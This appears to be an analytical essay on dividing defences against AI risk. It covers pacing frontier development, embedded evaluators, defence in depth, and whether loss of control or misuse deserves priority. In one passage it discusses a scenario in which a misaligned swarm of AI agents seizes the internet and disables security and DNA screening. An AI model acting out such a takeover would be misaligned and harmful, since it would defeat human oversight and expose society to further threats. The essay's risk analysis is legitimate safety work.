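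OpenAI's leaders proposed a movable ceiling on how far AI may exceed human ability. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article, says a company would have to show adequate protections for one level of capability before moving to the next. Any such ceiling requires a way to measure the driver, AI capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist acknowledged that labs calculate it differently, so their results are hard to compare.

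### What slowing down would achieve

In the calculation, surge prevention only makes surges rarer, but Amodei's main argument for pacing is that it gives safety work time to catch up. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught little about controlling more capable ones. He now thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

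The time that a delay gives defenders could be worth more than the reduction in surges. Suppose a society already has the four fragile defenses, with an E[n²] of 0.68. Halving the chance of a surge lowers this to 0.39. Making the four defenses hold in a surge lowers it to 0.30, even if surges stay just as common. Delay brings this larger benefit only if defenders use the time to strengthen the defenses.

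Along with its six-week delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving, according to UA.News. This is evidence that the company intended to use the time, though not that six weeks is enough.

Critics disagree about whether pacing goes too far or not far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety standard is still badly inadequate, so encouraging other companies to match it doesn't justify racing them.

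Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the need for a slowdown, but his company sells the chips used to train new models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from rivals. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually win such rules quietly over many years, while AI regulation is now being debated in public. Amodei says the law should apply only to companies at or near the frontier but leaves the exact threshold to regulators, so nobody yet knows whether the law would cover smaller developers.

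The small gap between competitors also limits what one company can achieve by waiting. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also puts those labs at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases. If one lab waits and another reaches the same ability a few weeks later, the driver has hardly slowed. Pacing therefore resembles the weakest-link case, in which the least cautious capable developer sets the level of protection.

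### Is an upstream measure a single point of failure?

A society that spent its whole budget on surge prevention would be relying on one measure. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes this objection to Amodei's plan. He argues, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, that the regulator would be a single point of failure, because Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

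The objection is about the spread of outcomes more than the average. Suppose surge prevention and each robust defense independently have a 30% chance of not working at all. E[n²] then rises to about 0.59 whether the planner buys surge prevention or two robust defenses. But surge prevention leaves society with no protection 30% of the time, compared with 9% for two robust defenses, because both would have to fail.

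The average also gets worse if the surge causes the upstream measure to fail. A pacing agreement might hold while every company is making slow progress but collapse when one makes a breakthrough, because the others would then have the most to lose by waiting. The agreement would then be another fragile defense. Weight security can weaken in a similar way, because attackers have more reason to steal better models.

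Embedded evaluators are supposed to make it harder to break an agreement undetected. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, and suggests organizations such as METR, which tests AI models, for the role. But if one organization supplied every company's evaluators, they could all share a blind spot, just as Irregular's configuration problem affected several developers' tests. Using different organizations would reduce this danger, though they would still share any rules the regulator set.

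The planner can also divide the money. Suppose two units buy one robust defense and the other two reduce the chance of a surge by 29%, the cut that would halve it if made twice. E[n] is then 0.30 and E[n²] is 0.51, the same as for surge prevention or two robust defenses, but the mixed package doesn't depend on a single measure. This works only if half an upstream program has some effect. If half is below the program's minimum effective scale, only the robust defense helps, and the figures are 0.35 and 0.64.

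### The case for balance across layers

The best-known argument for balance is about stages of protection against a given risk, not about different risks. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They write the probability of extinction from one risk as

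p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. Halving any of the three halves p, so they advise planners to ask which probability they can halve most often for the money. Because each layer has diminishing returns, a large enough budget should usually cover all three. A small budget may run out while one layer is still the best purchase.

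They make an exception when a layer is almost certain to fail. If a large asteroid strikes, there may be no way to keep the damage from becoming global, so g is close to 1. Money should then go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

The failure probability for each later layer has to be conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time in calm periods and 80% of the time in a surge, independently within each state, and surges again last 10% of the time. Each layer fails 17% of the time on average, and multiplying the three averages gives a 0.5% chance that all three fail. The true figure is 5.2%, because a risk that gets past one layer is more likely to have come during a surge, when the remaining layers are weak too. The chance of a surge is 10% at the start, 47% once a risk has got past prevention, and 88% once it has also got past response.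 The correct values are therefore 43% for g, the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and 71% for e, the chance that the last layer fails once both have failed.

Strengthening a layer only in calm periods hardly helps here. Halving the resilience layer's failures only in calm periods lowers p from 5.21% to 5.17%, while halving them only during a surge lowers it to 2.65%. So under strong dependence, balancing the layers is sound advice if each layer's improvement still works during a surge.

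Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they do not address how to divide money between risks, and they leave out interactions between layers. For example, they mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment, so a stronger response could weaken resilience. Their paper therefore supports funding prevention, response and resilience against a biological attack, but it does not support dividing money equally between biological attack and manipulation.

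The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends several layers of defense against AI risks because it believes no single intervention will manage them. It also looks for policies that would work under different views of where AI is heading. That is a reason to balance spending even when nobody knows how strongly the threats are linked.

### Loss of control first, or misuse first?

Some people prioritize loss of control. Casar and Sanders's bill targets systems that humans could not control. The Federation of American Scientists calls this outlook the "autonomous power" view, in which loss of control and concentrated power are the main dangers. Amodei also worries about misuse, but one of his two reasons for pacing is that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

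His scenario suggests why defense against loss of control could deserve more money than the harm from loss of control alone would justify. A swarm that controlled the internet could also disable network security and online DNA screening, exposing society to the other threats. Suppose a planner has four ideal defenses, and any loss of control disables the other three. Giving up the defense against loss of control would then add 0.074 expected catastrophes, while giving up any one of the others would add 0.042. Without this link, giving up any one of the four would add 0.05.

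This argument depends on the other defenses being worth protecting. With four fragile defenses, the figures are 0.024 for loss of control and 0.022 for any other threat. The difference is small because loss of control is most likely in a surge, when the fragile defenses have already failed and there is nothing left for it to undo. Someone who believes that a surge would defeat the other defenses needs a different reason to put loss of control first, such as the chance that loss of control would be terminal.

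Others would start with misuse. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell opposed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because it ignored existing misuse of AI and focused on hypothetical future threats. They criticized the letter's priorities but did not propose a way to divide a defense budget. The Federation of American Scientists describes a "normal technology" view, which holds that AI will spread through society as earlier technologies did. People who hold this view also worry about people gaining new abilities and institutions adopting AI badly.

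One reason to start with misuse is that planners know more about which defenses work. They can test whether a hospital can restore its backups, but there is no accepted test of whether a much more capable AI system would stay under control. The case for putting misuse first depends on these defenses continuing to work as AI improves, and on an uncontrolled system not disabling them. If AI attackers soon overwhelm them, what planners know about misuse will be out of date.

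A planner can compare the two positions by asking how likely a defense against loss of control is to work. Take the earlier case in which loss of control disables the other three defenses, and suppose those three are certain to halve their threats otherwise. If the planner has to give up one of the four defenses, they should keep the one against loss of control only if it has more than about a 51% chance of working. If loss of control disabled nothing else, keeping that defense would never be better on expected catastrophes, because each of the others would be certain to work and would prevent as many catastrophes as it would if it worked.
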